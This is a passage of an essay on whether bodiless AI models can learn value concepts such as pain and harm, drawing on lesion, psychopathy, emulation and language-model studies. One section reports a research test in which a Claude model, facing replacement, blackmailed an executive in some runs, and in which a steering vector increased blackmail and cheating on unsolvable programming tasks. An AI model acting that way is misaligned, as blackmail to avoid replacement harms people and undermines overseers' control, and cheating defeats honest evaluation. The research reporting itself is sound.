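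In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in adulthood. The patients answered most of the dilemmas like everyone else. For example, they rejected harming someone for a selfish reason. But they were more willing than others to do something horrible to one person to save several, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding.

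This is a real change in judgment, but it is probably not an error. Informed people disagree about the baby, so neither answer is a mistake by the standard of correct generalization. The patients seem to have lost some of the revulsion that leads others to refuse. In cases where people agree, the patients could still apply the concept of harm they had learned before the injury.

Damage in infancy has a very different outcome. Steven Anderson and colleagues described two such patients in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999). A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both came from stable homes and had normal basic cognitive abilities at 20 and 23, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. The woman had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to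 its needs.

Unlike people injured as adults, these two also reasoned poorly about moral questions. They approached dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten might. Anderson and his coauthors concluded that the damage had kept them from acquiring moral rules.

Two patients are weak evidence for that conclusion, but Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in a somewhat larger group in *Arrested development* (2014). People whose damage occurred in childhood or adolescence were more willing than others to endorse breaking rules or physically hurting someone for their own benefit. People whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts as firmly as the controls.

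*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* offers two explanations for why early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is worse than later damage, even though young brains usually recover better. Distant parts of the brain may need input from this region to develop normally. Or the region may help a child link each kind of situation with its emotional tone, so that someone who loses it later can still use what she has already learned. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* adds that the effects of early damage may become visible only years later, when social life becomes more demanding.

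These cases are the best human evidence that emotional signals matter while someone is acquiring moral concepts and matter less afterward. They also show that hearing the rules isn't always enough. Anderson's patients grew up among people who explained right and wrong to them, and they were intelligent enough to understand the explanations.

This evidence applies poorly to language models, however. A child presumably learns that hitting is wrong partly because her mother's anger upsets her, and a child whom nothing upsets may ignore the lesson. The emotion marks the error as one to learn from. In a language model, the training program adjusts the model in response to errors whether or not anything feels bad. The patients may therefore have failed to learn from words because of how human brains learn, not because the words lacked information.

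It is also unclear how much of the problem lies in the patients' concepts. Someone who endorses hurting a rival for money may believe it is acceptable, or may know it is wrong but want the money. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that patients with damage to this region are indifferent to moral violations and have little empathy for the victims, which would fit either explanation.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also involved in more than emotion. Newton describes a study in which people with damage to this region had impaired cognitive empathy but normal affective empathy, while people with damage to a nearby area, the inferior frontal gyrus, had the reverse. Researchers therefore can't treat ventromedial patients as people who have lost only emotion.

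### Psychopathy: knowing without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, manipulation and a lack of remorse. People with psychopathy have working bodies and can be hurt, so they are a natural test of whether someone can know right from wrong without caring about anyone.

For some years the evidence suggested that psychopaths couldn't distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people can, including small children. They think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In a small study in 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to make this distinction. But their mistake was to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs too, and prisoners might answer that way to seem reformed.

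In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to look good by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that other people considered half of the acts wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out that half. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some individual traits did.

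Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser came to a similar conclusion about moral dilemmas in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), which compared 14 psychopathic offenders with other offenders and healthy people. The psychopathic offenders' answers followed the same pattern as everyone else's. All the groups judged it less permissible to harm someone by physical contact than from a distance, even when both acts would save the same number of lives.

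In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with over 4,000 participants in *Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?* People with more psychopathic traits judged moral questions somewhat differently, but the correlations were weak, between about 0.1 and 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 means that one measure accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other, which is too little to explain why some of these people behave badly.

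The title of Cima's paper goes further than her data. The offenders' questionnaire answers matched other people's, which shows that they knew what people generally think. Aharoni's task tested exactly that knowledge. Taber-Thomas and his coauthors found that people with psychopathy, like those with early brain damage, were more willing to endorse harming others for their own gain. The harm in Cima's dilemmas saved other people and offered no such gain, so psychopathic offenders may give ordinary verdicts as long as they have nothing to gain.

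The offenders, like the skilled torturer, show that even someone who learned about pain in the ordinary way can know what hurts without caring. A good score on such a questionnaire would therefore be a poor guide to how a system would act if left in charge of a ward.

Everyone in these studies has a body and something at stake. The patients without pain still get hungry and thirsty, catch fevers, fall in love and fear losing their children. Blind people have four other senses and a lot of practice getting around. The paraplegic patients had normal feeling in their upper bodies. Such people may judge well because they can draw on other bodily experience. When they judge badly, the gene or accident that caused their condition may have affected more than the ability being studied. These cases can show that a particular kind of experience isn't necessary, but a language model lacks all of these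 kinds of experience at once.

### What an emulated brain would keep

The contrast between early and late damage bears more directly on brain emulation. Suppose technicians scan an experienced nurse's brain and run the copy on a computer without connecting it to a body. She learned her concepts in the normal way and lost her body as an adult, so she resembles Koenigs's patients more than Anderson's. On that evidence, she would probably keep her grasp of pain, harm, fairness and care, and judge most cases as she did before.

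Koenigs's patients lost part of the brain but kept the body that sends it signals, whereas the nurse would have a whole brain that received no such signals. People with autonomic failure, in whom the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating stop working properly, may be a closer match. Newton cites a study in which they scored lower for affective empathy than others of the same age and sex. The questionnaire measured their emotional responses, not their ability to judge how bad someone else's injury is, so the result suggests that the nurse might feel less for her patients, but not that she would misjudge their injuries.

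The nurse might not even lose the feelings at once. Damasio proposed that the brain can represent how the body would react without waiting for it to react. If he is right, her brain could draw on decades of practice to keep producing something like the feeling of a tightening chest when she thinks of the straps.

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition that can follow damage to the posterior insula, a brain region that integrates signals from the body. Gerrans describes patients who report feeling pain, sometimes intense, but who aren't distressed by it and don't try to escape it. So people who have minded pain all their lives can stop minding it when the brain's handling of bodily signals changes. Gerrans's account is about the patients' own pain and doesn't establish whether they also came to take other people's pain less seriously.

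People who suffer brain damage as adults still have bodies, and continue to feel hunger, tiredness and cold. An emulated nurse who ran for 50 years without a body would have only memories of these feelings, and no way to refresh them. She would be most reliable soon after the scan, and about devices like those she had used. Her advantage over a language model might shrink over time as both came to rely on reports from people with bodies.

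### Simulating a body for an emulation

People who have planned for brain emulation generally expect to give the emulation a body of some kind. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which sets out the technical requirements, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body. They call this working assumption brain-centredness.

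In their scheme, a body simulation provides external embodiment by translating between the brain's signals and the surroundings, so that a command to the arm moves a simulated or robotic arm. It also provides a form of internal embodiment by tracking the aspects of the body's state that affect the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough information of the right kind to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels nearly or entirely like the original. The difference matters for value concepts because an adequate body could leave out almost everything that makes the restraint vest unpleasant. The emulation might be able to reach and see, but not feel an itch, a full bladder or panic when something squeezes its chest. A nurse with such a body could inspect the vest but would learn very little by trying it on.

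The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reassesses progress since the roadmap, treats emulation and embodiment together as one of three core capabilities the field needs, alongside recording brain activity and mapping brain wiring. It reviews this work in worms, young zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans.

Simulated bodies already exist for some small animals. NeuroMechFly, a digital fruit fly from a laboratory in Lausanne, has jointed legs that push against simulated ground, and a later version can also see and smell. Its developers built it to study how flies move and sense their surroundings, and it gives the program controlling it few signals that resemble hunger or injury. A human emulation would need a far more complete simulated body. Without one, the brainstem and hypothalamus, which regulate breathing, blood sugar and temperature, would send out commands and get no signals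 back. At worst, the emulation might feel as though she were suffocating.

Developers who could build a convincing simulated body would have to decide whether it should feel pain. Leaving pain out would be kinder, and it would make the nurse like someone who lost the ability to feel pain in middle age but still remembered it. Those memories would give her a better starting point than Danziger's patients, who never had them. But each time she caught her simulated hand in a door and felt nothing, she would be gathering the same misleading evidence they did.

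## What text-only training teaches models about value concepts

Unlike an emulated nurse, a language model has no memory of being in pain. Defenders of language models reply that this may not matter, because people write down so much of what their bodies teach them that text can substitute for a body. This distributional reply requires that people's bodily experience affects what they write, that training recovers what the text reflects of that experience, and that whatever writers leave out makes little difference to value judgments.

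Some traces of bodily experience are easy to find in text. Writers rarely state that soup can scald, but they describe people blowing on it, a waiter warning that the bowl is hot, and a toddler screaming after she pulls a pan off the stove. To predict such text well, a model has to assign a high probability to a scream after the toddler pulls the pan down.

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes Taniguchi and colleagues' general version of the idea. They suggest that language grows out of many embodied people trying to make sense of the world together, making it a pooled record of what each has learned. With enough text, a language model should then reproduce what people have in common, though it couldn't predict what goes on inside one particular person. If so, its answers should match the average person's even on questions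 about bodily sensation.

Omissions in text are harder to assess. Ward staff might record that they put a restraint vest on a man at 14:00 and took it off at 20:00, without adding that he couldn't scratch his nose for six hours. Former patients have described such things in memoirs and complaints. To recognize what the record omits, a model would therefore have to connect it with those accounts, although the two kinds of text have hardly any words in common.

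In *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations capable of reflecting meaningful fairness assessments* (2022), Ahmed Izzidien tested whether word vectors capture fairness. He used an older kind, in which each word has the same vector in every context. He built a single direction to represent fairness from opposed words, such as "joy" and "pain" or "reward" and "sanction", then measured how closely the vectors of various verbs aligned with it. Verbs such as "thank" came out as fair and verbs such as "insult" as unfair, although nobody had trained the vectors to judge fairness.

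Izzidien's method could separate care from harm, which the toy table of word counts could not. But he chose the opposed words himself, so he supplied part of the theory. A fixed vector also gives "restrain" the same score whether a nurse steadies a man about to fall or ties one down for ringing his bell too often.

### Rating words as people do

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 words that appear in two collections of human ratings. The Lancaster norms contain ratings for six senses and five kinds of bodily action. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and concreteness. The researchers gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and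 Google's PaLM and Gemini.

When the researchers asked how much "you" experience a word through the senses, the model answered that it has no body, so they asked how much human beings experience it instead. The revised question tests cognitive empathy, which suits the boundary claim because a system that reviews ward records also has to work out what people experience.

The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with one person's as closely as another person's did. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven scales they classed as non-sensorimotor, they found no evidence that the models fell short. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action, and GPT-4 produced the ratings in all six.

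Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom write about movement, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Either explanation would matter for the vest, because much of its harm comes from preventing movement.

The label "non-sensorimotor" covers valence and arousal because the questions about them don't mention a sense or a body part. Xu and colleagues say the label doesn't mean these scales have nothing to do with the body. A racing heart is part of what people mean by arousal. So the finding that text alone captures non-sensorimotor features doesn't show that it captures only features with little connection to the body.

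The six senses included inner sensation, on which the models differed greatly. The last column of the table compares a model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. A value of 0 would mean the two levels of agreement were equal, and larger values mean the model did worse.

| Model | Valence: correlation with average human ratings | Interoception: shortfall from agreement between people (*d*) |
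|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| PaLM | 0.78 | 3.46 |
| Gemini | 0.87 | 4.06 |

Although GPT-4 had never sensed anything inside a body, its ratings of inner sensation matched an individual person's almost as closely as two people's ratings matched each other. This supports the distributional reply only modestly, because individual ratings are noisy, so matching one person as well as another person does is easier than matching the average. The other three models matched people's ratings far less closely, so training on a lot of text doesn't guarantee the result.

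All four models did well on valence, the scale closest to value. But a word's valence is only a rough guide to whether the thing it names is good or bad, and judging value requires separating the two. "Injection", for example, is an unpleasant word for something that usually helps.

The models' ratings of arousal matched people's less reliably than their ratings of valence did. When the researchers repeated the test with a second set of human ratings, GPT-4's correlation for valence fell only from 0.93 to 0.88, while its correlation for arousal fell from 0.64 to 0.43 and Gemini's from 0.66 to 0.15. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the later model GPT-4o, whose ratings of emotional words and images often correlated with people's at 0.9 or more but matched less closely on arousal.

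Text seems to convey whether something is good or bad better than it conveys how strongly people react to it. Judgments about pain often depend on the strength of that reaction, as with the implant that causes a faint but constant burning.

### Did pictures make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that are closely related to vision in people's ratings. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. They suggest that training on pictures contributed to these improvements.

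In a controlled test of whether pictures help, developers would train the same model twice on the same text, once with pictures and once without. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 doesn't meet that standard, because the models differed in many other ways and OpenAI has not published enough about either for outsiders to separate the causes, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so pictures can't explain its success.

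A further problem is that the researchers' measure of how closely a scale is related to vision ignores whether the relation is positive or negative. Interoception counts as one of the more vision-related scales, probably because people tend to rate a word such as "serenity" high for inner sensation and low for sight. A model could improve on such words simply by learning which things can't be seen.

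The models are also old. The researchers collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023, and developers have since replaced all four models several times.

### Illness, inner sensation and practice

Averages across thousands of words can hide errors on the words that matter most for harm. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that models rated inner sensation too high for words that merely evoke emotion, such as "burden", "majesty" and "poem", and too low for diseases such as "leukemia" and "rabies".

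One possible reason is that much of what people write about leukemia concerns cells, drugs and survival rates, whereas "burden" appears in sentences about how people feel. A system that learned about illness mainly from clinical prose might underestimate how ill a patient feels. However, few of the people who rated "leukemia" can have had it, so their high ratings may reflect dread of the disease more than knowledge of it, and it isn't clear that the models were wrong.

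*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* tests the prediction that models should match the average person. It compares how models and people relate beauty and arousal to bodily sensations, and finds substantial discrepancies even after averaging over many people. It concludes that some inner sensations remain hard to learn from language, however many embodied people produced it. The study concerns beauty rather than harm, so it bears on value concepts only indirectly, but it counts against the idea that text pooled from many people covers everything they have in common.

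Even matching the average human rating would not always be enough. GPT-4o's emotional ratings varied much less than people's. A man with claustrophobia will find the vest far worse than most patients would, and a judge that always gave the typical answer would underestimate his distress.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning could correct such ratings. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They measured how closely the model matched people in which words it treated as similar in sensory and bodily terms. The correlation rose from 0.19 before training to 0.72 after. Training on ratings of Dutch words raised the correlation for English words to 0.58.

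The ratings may have supplied something the text lacked, because they came from people with bodies. Or the model may already have had most of the information and needed to learn how people use a scale from 0 to 5. An odd result supports the second explanation. Before the training, the model's ratings of how much people experience things by seeing them correlated with human ratings at −0.08. GPT-4o-mini accepts pictures and can describe them, so it very likely had some information about which things people can see.

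If the second reading is right, low scores in studies of this kind partly measure how a model handles the questionnaire. But when Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge, its ratings barely improved, and its ratings of inner sensation didn't improve at all. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to rate "itch" correctly will consider itching when it reviews the use of a vest.

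### What comes to mind for "justice"

A questionnaire tells the model which aspect of a word to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also tested what models produce without that help. It repeated two experiments psychologists had run on people. In one, 21 models each listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. In the other, the models gave five clues to help someone guess a word, and the main analysis covered 236 abstract words. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

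The researchers sorted the answers to the first experiment into sensory and motor properties, social situations, internal states and emotions, and verbal associations. Compared with people, the models listed far more verbal associations and far fewer internal states and emotions. For "justice", say, a person might write "court", "anger", "victim" and "relief", and a model might write "law", "equality", "scales" and "rights". (These answers are invented.)

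Chlapanis and colleagues compared models with people by calculating what share of the answers to each word fell into each category, then correlating the models' shares with people's across all the words. The best model's average correlation was about 0.37, whereas two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97. In the clue-giving experiment, the best models reached between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with about 0.91 for people.

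Suppose feelings make up 30% of people's answers for "justice", 60% for "guilt" and 10% for "theory". A model that mentioned feelings exactly half as often would have 15%, 30% and 5%, but its correlation with people would still be a perfect 1, because correlation ignores the overall level. The models' low scores therefore mean that they not only mentioned feelings less often than people did, but also mentioned them for different words.

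If a model judged whether a ward used the vest fairly by what it lists for "justice", it would check that staff had followed the policy and applied it equally. It might overlook the resentment of a man who believes the staff singled him out. The clinic that always called one housing estate last would pass a similar review.

### Is listing a test of understanding?

One objection is that the experiments measure a style of answering, and Chlapanis and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for it. In a third experiment, the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including emotion, morality and social content. This time the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. The limit set by human agreement is about 0.89 in the main text but about 0.78 in an appendix, so the model was either moderately below people or almost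 level with them.

The ratings also suggest that part of the weakness Xu, Peng and colleagues found has shrunk. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.87 on the sensory dimensions, but only 0.39 on movement. None of the 14 dimensions concerned sensations inside the body, so the experiment can't show whether newer models have improved on those.

Other features of the listing results also fit the objection. Larger models did not do better. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.37 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, but few people would conclude that the small model understands justice better. The models also fell well short of people on concrete words, where the best score was 0.53, so some of the gap has to do with listing in general.

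The comparison with people is also harsher than it looks. The human limit is the agreement between two whole groups, and one person who listed four things per word would also fall well below it. The models also had to say what came to mind rather than predict what people would list, although prediction is closer to what correct generalization requires.

Neither translation nor automated sorting explains the results. The human answers in the first experiment concerned German words, and the researchers used translations of those words, but the second experiment used English words and had much the same outcome. A language model sorted the answers into categories, but when the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.014.

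Chlapanis and colleagues blame text-prediction training, which rewards a model for knowing which words go together. They may be right, but the models were also later trained as assistants, which could favour tidy, encyclopedic answers. Running the same experiment on the models as they were before assistant training would help separate the two causes.

The objection refutes the claim that models lack the relevant knowledge, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on them. A system that reviews ward records isn't given a list of dimensions to rate. It has to raise the question of how the vest feels without prompting, and a model that answers well only when someone mentions feelings may never raise it. Similarly, the blind volunteers knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them. Scores for models' verdicts on moral dilemmas don't measure whether a model will raise such questions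 unprompted, because a dilemma usually states who will get hurt.

### Concepts from prediction alone

The strongest evidence for the distributional reply comes from models trained only to predict text, with no training on human feedback. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such models in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, mainly using LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

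The researchers used a reverse-dictionary task, in which the model received a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to supply the word. Given 24 examples of the format, it produced the exact word intended 89% of the time. The researchers then took the model's internal vector for each description and tested whether the vectors were related to each other in the same way as people's concepts.

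The model's vectors largely matched how people judge objects. About 91% of the time, they placed objects in the same categories people use. They also predicted how people rate things on particular features, such as the speed of various animals, with strong correlations for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature. In another test, people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a limit of about 68% set by how often people agreed with one another.

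The model made most of its errors where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that people born blind have a similar gap in their knowledge of colour.

The model's success fits conceptual role theory and is a serious problem for the strongest form of the meaning claim. It is less informative about value concepts, because most of the tests concerned objects and the researchers leave a fuller study of abstract concepts to future work. If pain resembles colour, as the comparison with blindness suggested, we would also expect the method to do worst on pain.

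Xu, Zhang and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily use these vectors when it writes ordinary text, which recalls the listing experiments. A model may have a well-organized concept of harm and still write a report without using it.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers can check whether a model uses a concept by changing the concept's internal pattern and observing the effect. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). The model accepts pictures as well as text, but it has no body.

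They extracted a vector for each of 171 emotion words in four steps:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity over each emotion's stories.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

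To illustrate step 3 with made-up numbers, suppose two internal units average 3 and 1 for stories about fear, and 1 and 1 for stories about all the emotions. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives a fear vector of (2, 0), so only the first unit distinguishes fear from the rest.

The vectors had a human-like arrangement. The main dimension along which they varied ran from pleasant to unpleasant emotions (valence) and correlated with human ratings at 0.81. Another ran from calm to intense (arousal) and correlated at 0.66. So the model's internal activity, too, matched human ratings more closely for valence than for arousal.

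In one experiment relevant to harm, a user tells a model that he feels great, that he has taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol), that his pain has gone and that he would like more. The researchers changed only the dose. When it rose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the vector for "terrified" became more active, most of all just before the model's reply. The user doesn't complain of any symptoms, so the model had to recognize the danger from the dose.

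The case resembles the silent video clips in which the patients born unable to feel pain underrated the pain shown. But medical handbooks describe the danger of a paracetamol overdose, so a model could have learned about it from text. A better test of the boundary claim would use a vest that no one has written about, vary its strap tension, and check whether the model's response changes at the tension that alarms informed nurses.

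### What steering changed

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it processed a text. They first had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, an increase of that size would raise the model's chance of choosing an activity from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

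Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes a more troubling test in which the model plays an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that had no honest solution, sometimes in prose with no hint of emotion.

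These results show that the vectors cause behaviour rather than just correlating with it. As Sofroniew and colleagues note, the results do not show that the model feels anything. Predicting the text of a novel requires predicting what a desperate character will do next. A model that has learned this pattern can also use it when the character is an AI assistant, whether or not anyone is desperate.

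The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and found no good evidence of one. The vectors mostly follow the current passage, so when the model writes a story, they track the characters' feelings. When the researchers searched for a more permanent pattern, they found a detector that worked on their own dialogues but responded to unemotional passages in ordinary documents. The model may still look back at earlier text to recover how a character felt. An animal, by contrast, stays hungry until it eats, whatever else it is attending to.

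The findings on the caring claim are mixed. The "loving" vector became more active as the model began its replies, whatever emotion the user had expressed. A pattern that shapes replies this way might be part of the settled tendency that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would accept in place of sentiment. But that tendency is not very settled if the model resorts to blackmail when another pattern becomes strong enough.

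The blackmail test also shows that a model without a body can learn from text how people behave when they have something to lose. The model acted like someone desperate to avoid replacement, with worse results for everyone else. Anyone who hopes that stakes will make a system kinder has to explain why real stakes would have a better effect than imitated ones.

### Looking for pain

Sofroniew and colleagues chose to study emotions, but expected models to represent hunger and physical discomfort as well. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of 25 open models from five families, reports finding a single direction in a model's internal activity that responds more to statements about pain than to statements about fear, other negative emotions, bad events or bodily sensations that don't hurt.

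If the result holds up, text teaches a model a concept of pain that is more specific than general badness. However, the researchers define pain by its role, as a typically disliked state that leads to avoidance and disrupts thinking, and they include grief and humiliation. Their direction may therefore correspond to what a burn and a bereavement have in common. It would then leave out how a sting differs from an ache, and a judge of the vest would need some grasp of both sensations.

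*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether a model would report a pain state that researchers had injected into its internal activity, much as the Anthropic team had done with emotions. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But when they simply asked the model while the state was present, it reported the state no more often than in matched comparisons, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

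A model's statements are therefore a poor guide to what pain-related states it has or what those states do. Even an eloquent description of pain may have little connection with the state that affects the model's choices. Overseers who want to know whether a system will recognize a patient's pain would learn more from its judgments on unfamiliar cases than from asking it what it understands.

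## What cameras and robot bodies add

A model that learns only from text can be trained on a report that a man spent six hours in a restraint vest, but not on footage of him stretching his neck to reach an itch. One reply to critics such as Harnad is to add pictures, then video, then a robot arm, and Bengio gave Harnad an answer of this kind.

The reply works for value concepts only if pictures contain some of what writers leave out. Training also has to connect what the camera records with the model's concept of harm, and the model has to use that connection when it judges a case. A system could recognize every strap and grimace in a ward video and still base its judgment on a sentence in the record that calls the vest gentle.

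### Where a robot's concept of harm comes from

A vision-language model has already learned about harm from text and labelled pictures before it is trained to control a robot. Learning to copy recorded movements probably teaches it little more about harm, because the training score measures how far a predicted movement is from the recorded one, not how the movement affects anyone.

Suppose a recording shows someone putting a kettle down on a table. A predicted movement could put it 2 centimetres too far to the left, on bare wood, or 2 centimetres too far to the right, on a child's fingers. If the score is the squared distance, both errors get the same score, 2² = 4. People who record demonstrations also try not to hurt anyone, so the robot gets few examples of what to avoid.

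Developers therefore add safety in other ways. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several safety layers in Google DeepMind's robot models. At the top, the model reasons about whether an action is safe before it acts. At the bottom, separate controls prevent collisions, such as an arm hitting a patient. Only the top layer could work out that the patient shouldn't be tied down.

The top layer works partly from written rules. According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws are in English. Robots that run on language models can take instructions in English, so the paper proposes giving them written "constitutions". A program generates the rules and amends them, and the amendments tend to make the rules more general.

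*Gemini Robotics* (2025) provides some evidence that a robot's concept of harm comes mostly from the model it starts with. It compares Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, with Gemini Robotics-ER, a version trained further to reason about physical space and actions. The two models judged safety about equally well, both in pictures and in written scenarios based on injury reports. Yet Kadambi and colleagues report that, without prior examples, Robotics-ER completed about twice as many robot tasks as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

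So the extra training improved the robot's ability to act much more than its ability to recognize danger, even though the developers had also trained Robotics-ER on safety questions of this kind. The comparison doesn't show that the concept came from text alone, because the general model had also learned from pictures. It also doesn't test what a robot could learn from being knocked or burned, since Robotics-ER's training included neither.

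### The same moral case in words and pictures

In 2021, Sandro Pezzelle, Ece Takmaz and Raquel Fernández compared models trained on text and pictures with models trained on text alone. Pictures brought the models closer to people's judgments of how similar two words are, but only for concrete words, not abstract ones. A fair decision is harder to show in a photograph than an elephant is, because the photograph may just show people at a table. Those models are now obsolete, and the later comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 couldn't isolate the effect of pictures.

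Researchers have since given models the same moral cases as pictures and as text. For *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 1,160 everyday scenes in which someone does something wrong, each shown as a computer-generated picture with a speech bubble. Models had to say whether the behaviour was wrong, identify the kind of wrong, and choose what the character should say. The researchers also tested some models, later including GPT-5, on written descriptions instead of the pictures. Random guessing would score 0.381.

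| Model | Written version | Picture version | Care scenes, in pictures | Fairness scenes, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.728 | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.908 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.678 | 0.710 | 0.755 | 0.851 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.670 | 0.699 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.681 | 0.476 | 0.538 | 0.467 |

Pictures slightly helped the three stronger models but greatly hurt mPLUG-Owl2, an older and smaller model. The stronger models also did better on fairness than on care. This may be because fairness is easier to learn from text, or because the fairness scenes were easier.

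Yan and colleagues also attributed each error to vision if the model got the written version right and the picture wrong, or to moral reasoning if it got both wrong. Larger models in the same family made fewer vision errors but about as many moral reasoning errors, which suggests that seeing better doesn't by itself improve a model's moral concepts.

But much of the moral content is in the speech bubbles. For the first task, the researchers made an acceptable version of each scene by changing only what the character says. A model has to read to tell the two versions apart, so this task doesn't test whether it can see that someone is being harmed.

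In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas in which an action saves some people and kills others. They presented each dilemma as a short text, as a video-game-style picture, and as the model's own written description of that picture.

When the dilemma was in text, Llama 3.2 90B's choices depended on the numbers. Its probability of acting was about 0.1 when acting would save one person and kill ten, and about 0.6 when it would save ten and kill one. When the dilemma was a picture, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely chose to act in the text version but almost always did in the picture version, even when acting would kill far more people than it saved. The models' own descriptions of the pictures mostly led to the same choices as the short texts, so the extra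 detail in the pictures probably didn't cause the difference.

Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast human intuition overriding careful thought, and suggest that safety training done mainly on text doesn't carry over to images. A simpler possible explanation is that the models had to read the written dilemma from the same picture as the scene. They could copy the words out almost perfectly, but they may still make less use of a number they read in a picture than of one they receive as text. Showing the models a picture of the text without the scene would help separate the two explanations.

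In text, the models preferred to save the poor over the rich and women over men, and these preferences nearly disappeared in pictures. This change isn't clearly an error, because informed people disagree about whether such preferences are justified. But almost everyone thinks ten deaths are worse than one, so a model that ignores the number of deaths is misapplying the concept of harm. Some models were less affected by the format than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash was fairly consistent across the three formats, and a larger Qwen model was more consistent than a smaller one.

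### When the verdict depends on the picture

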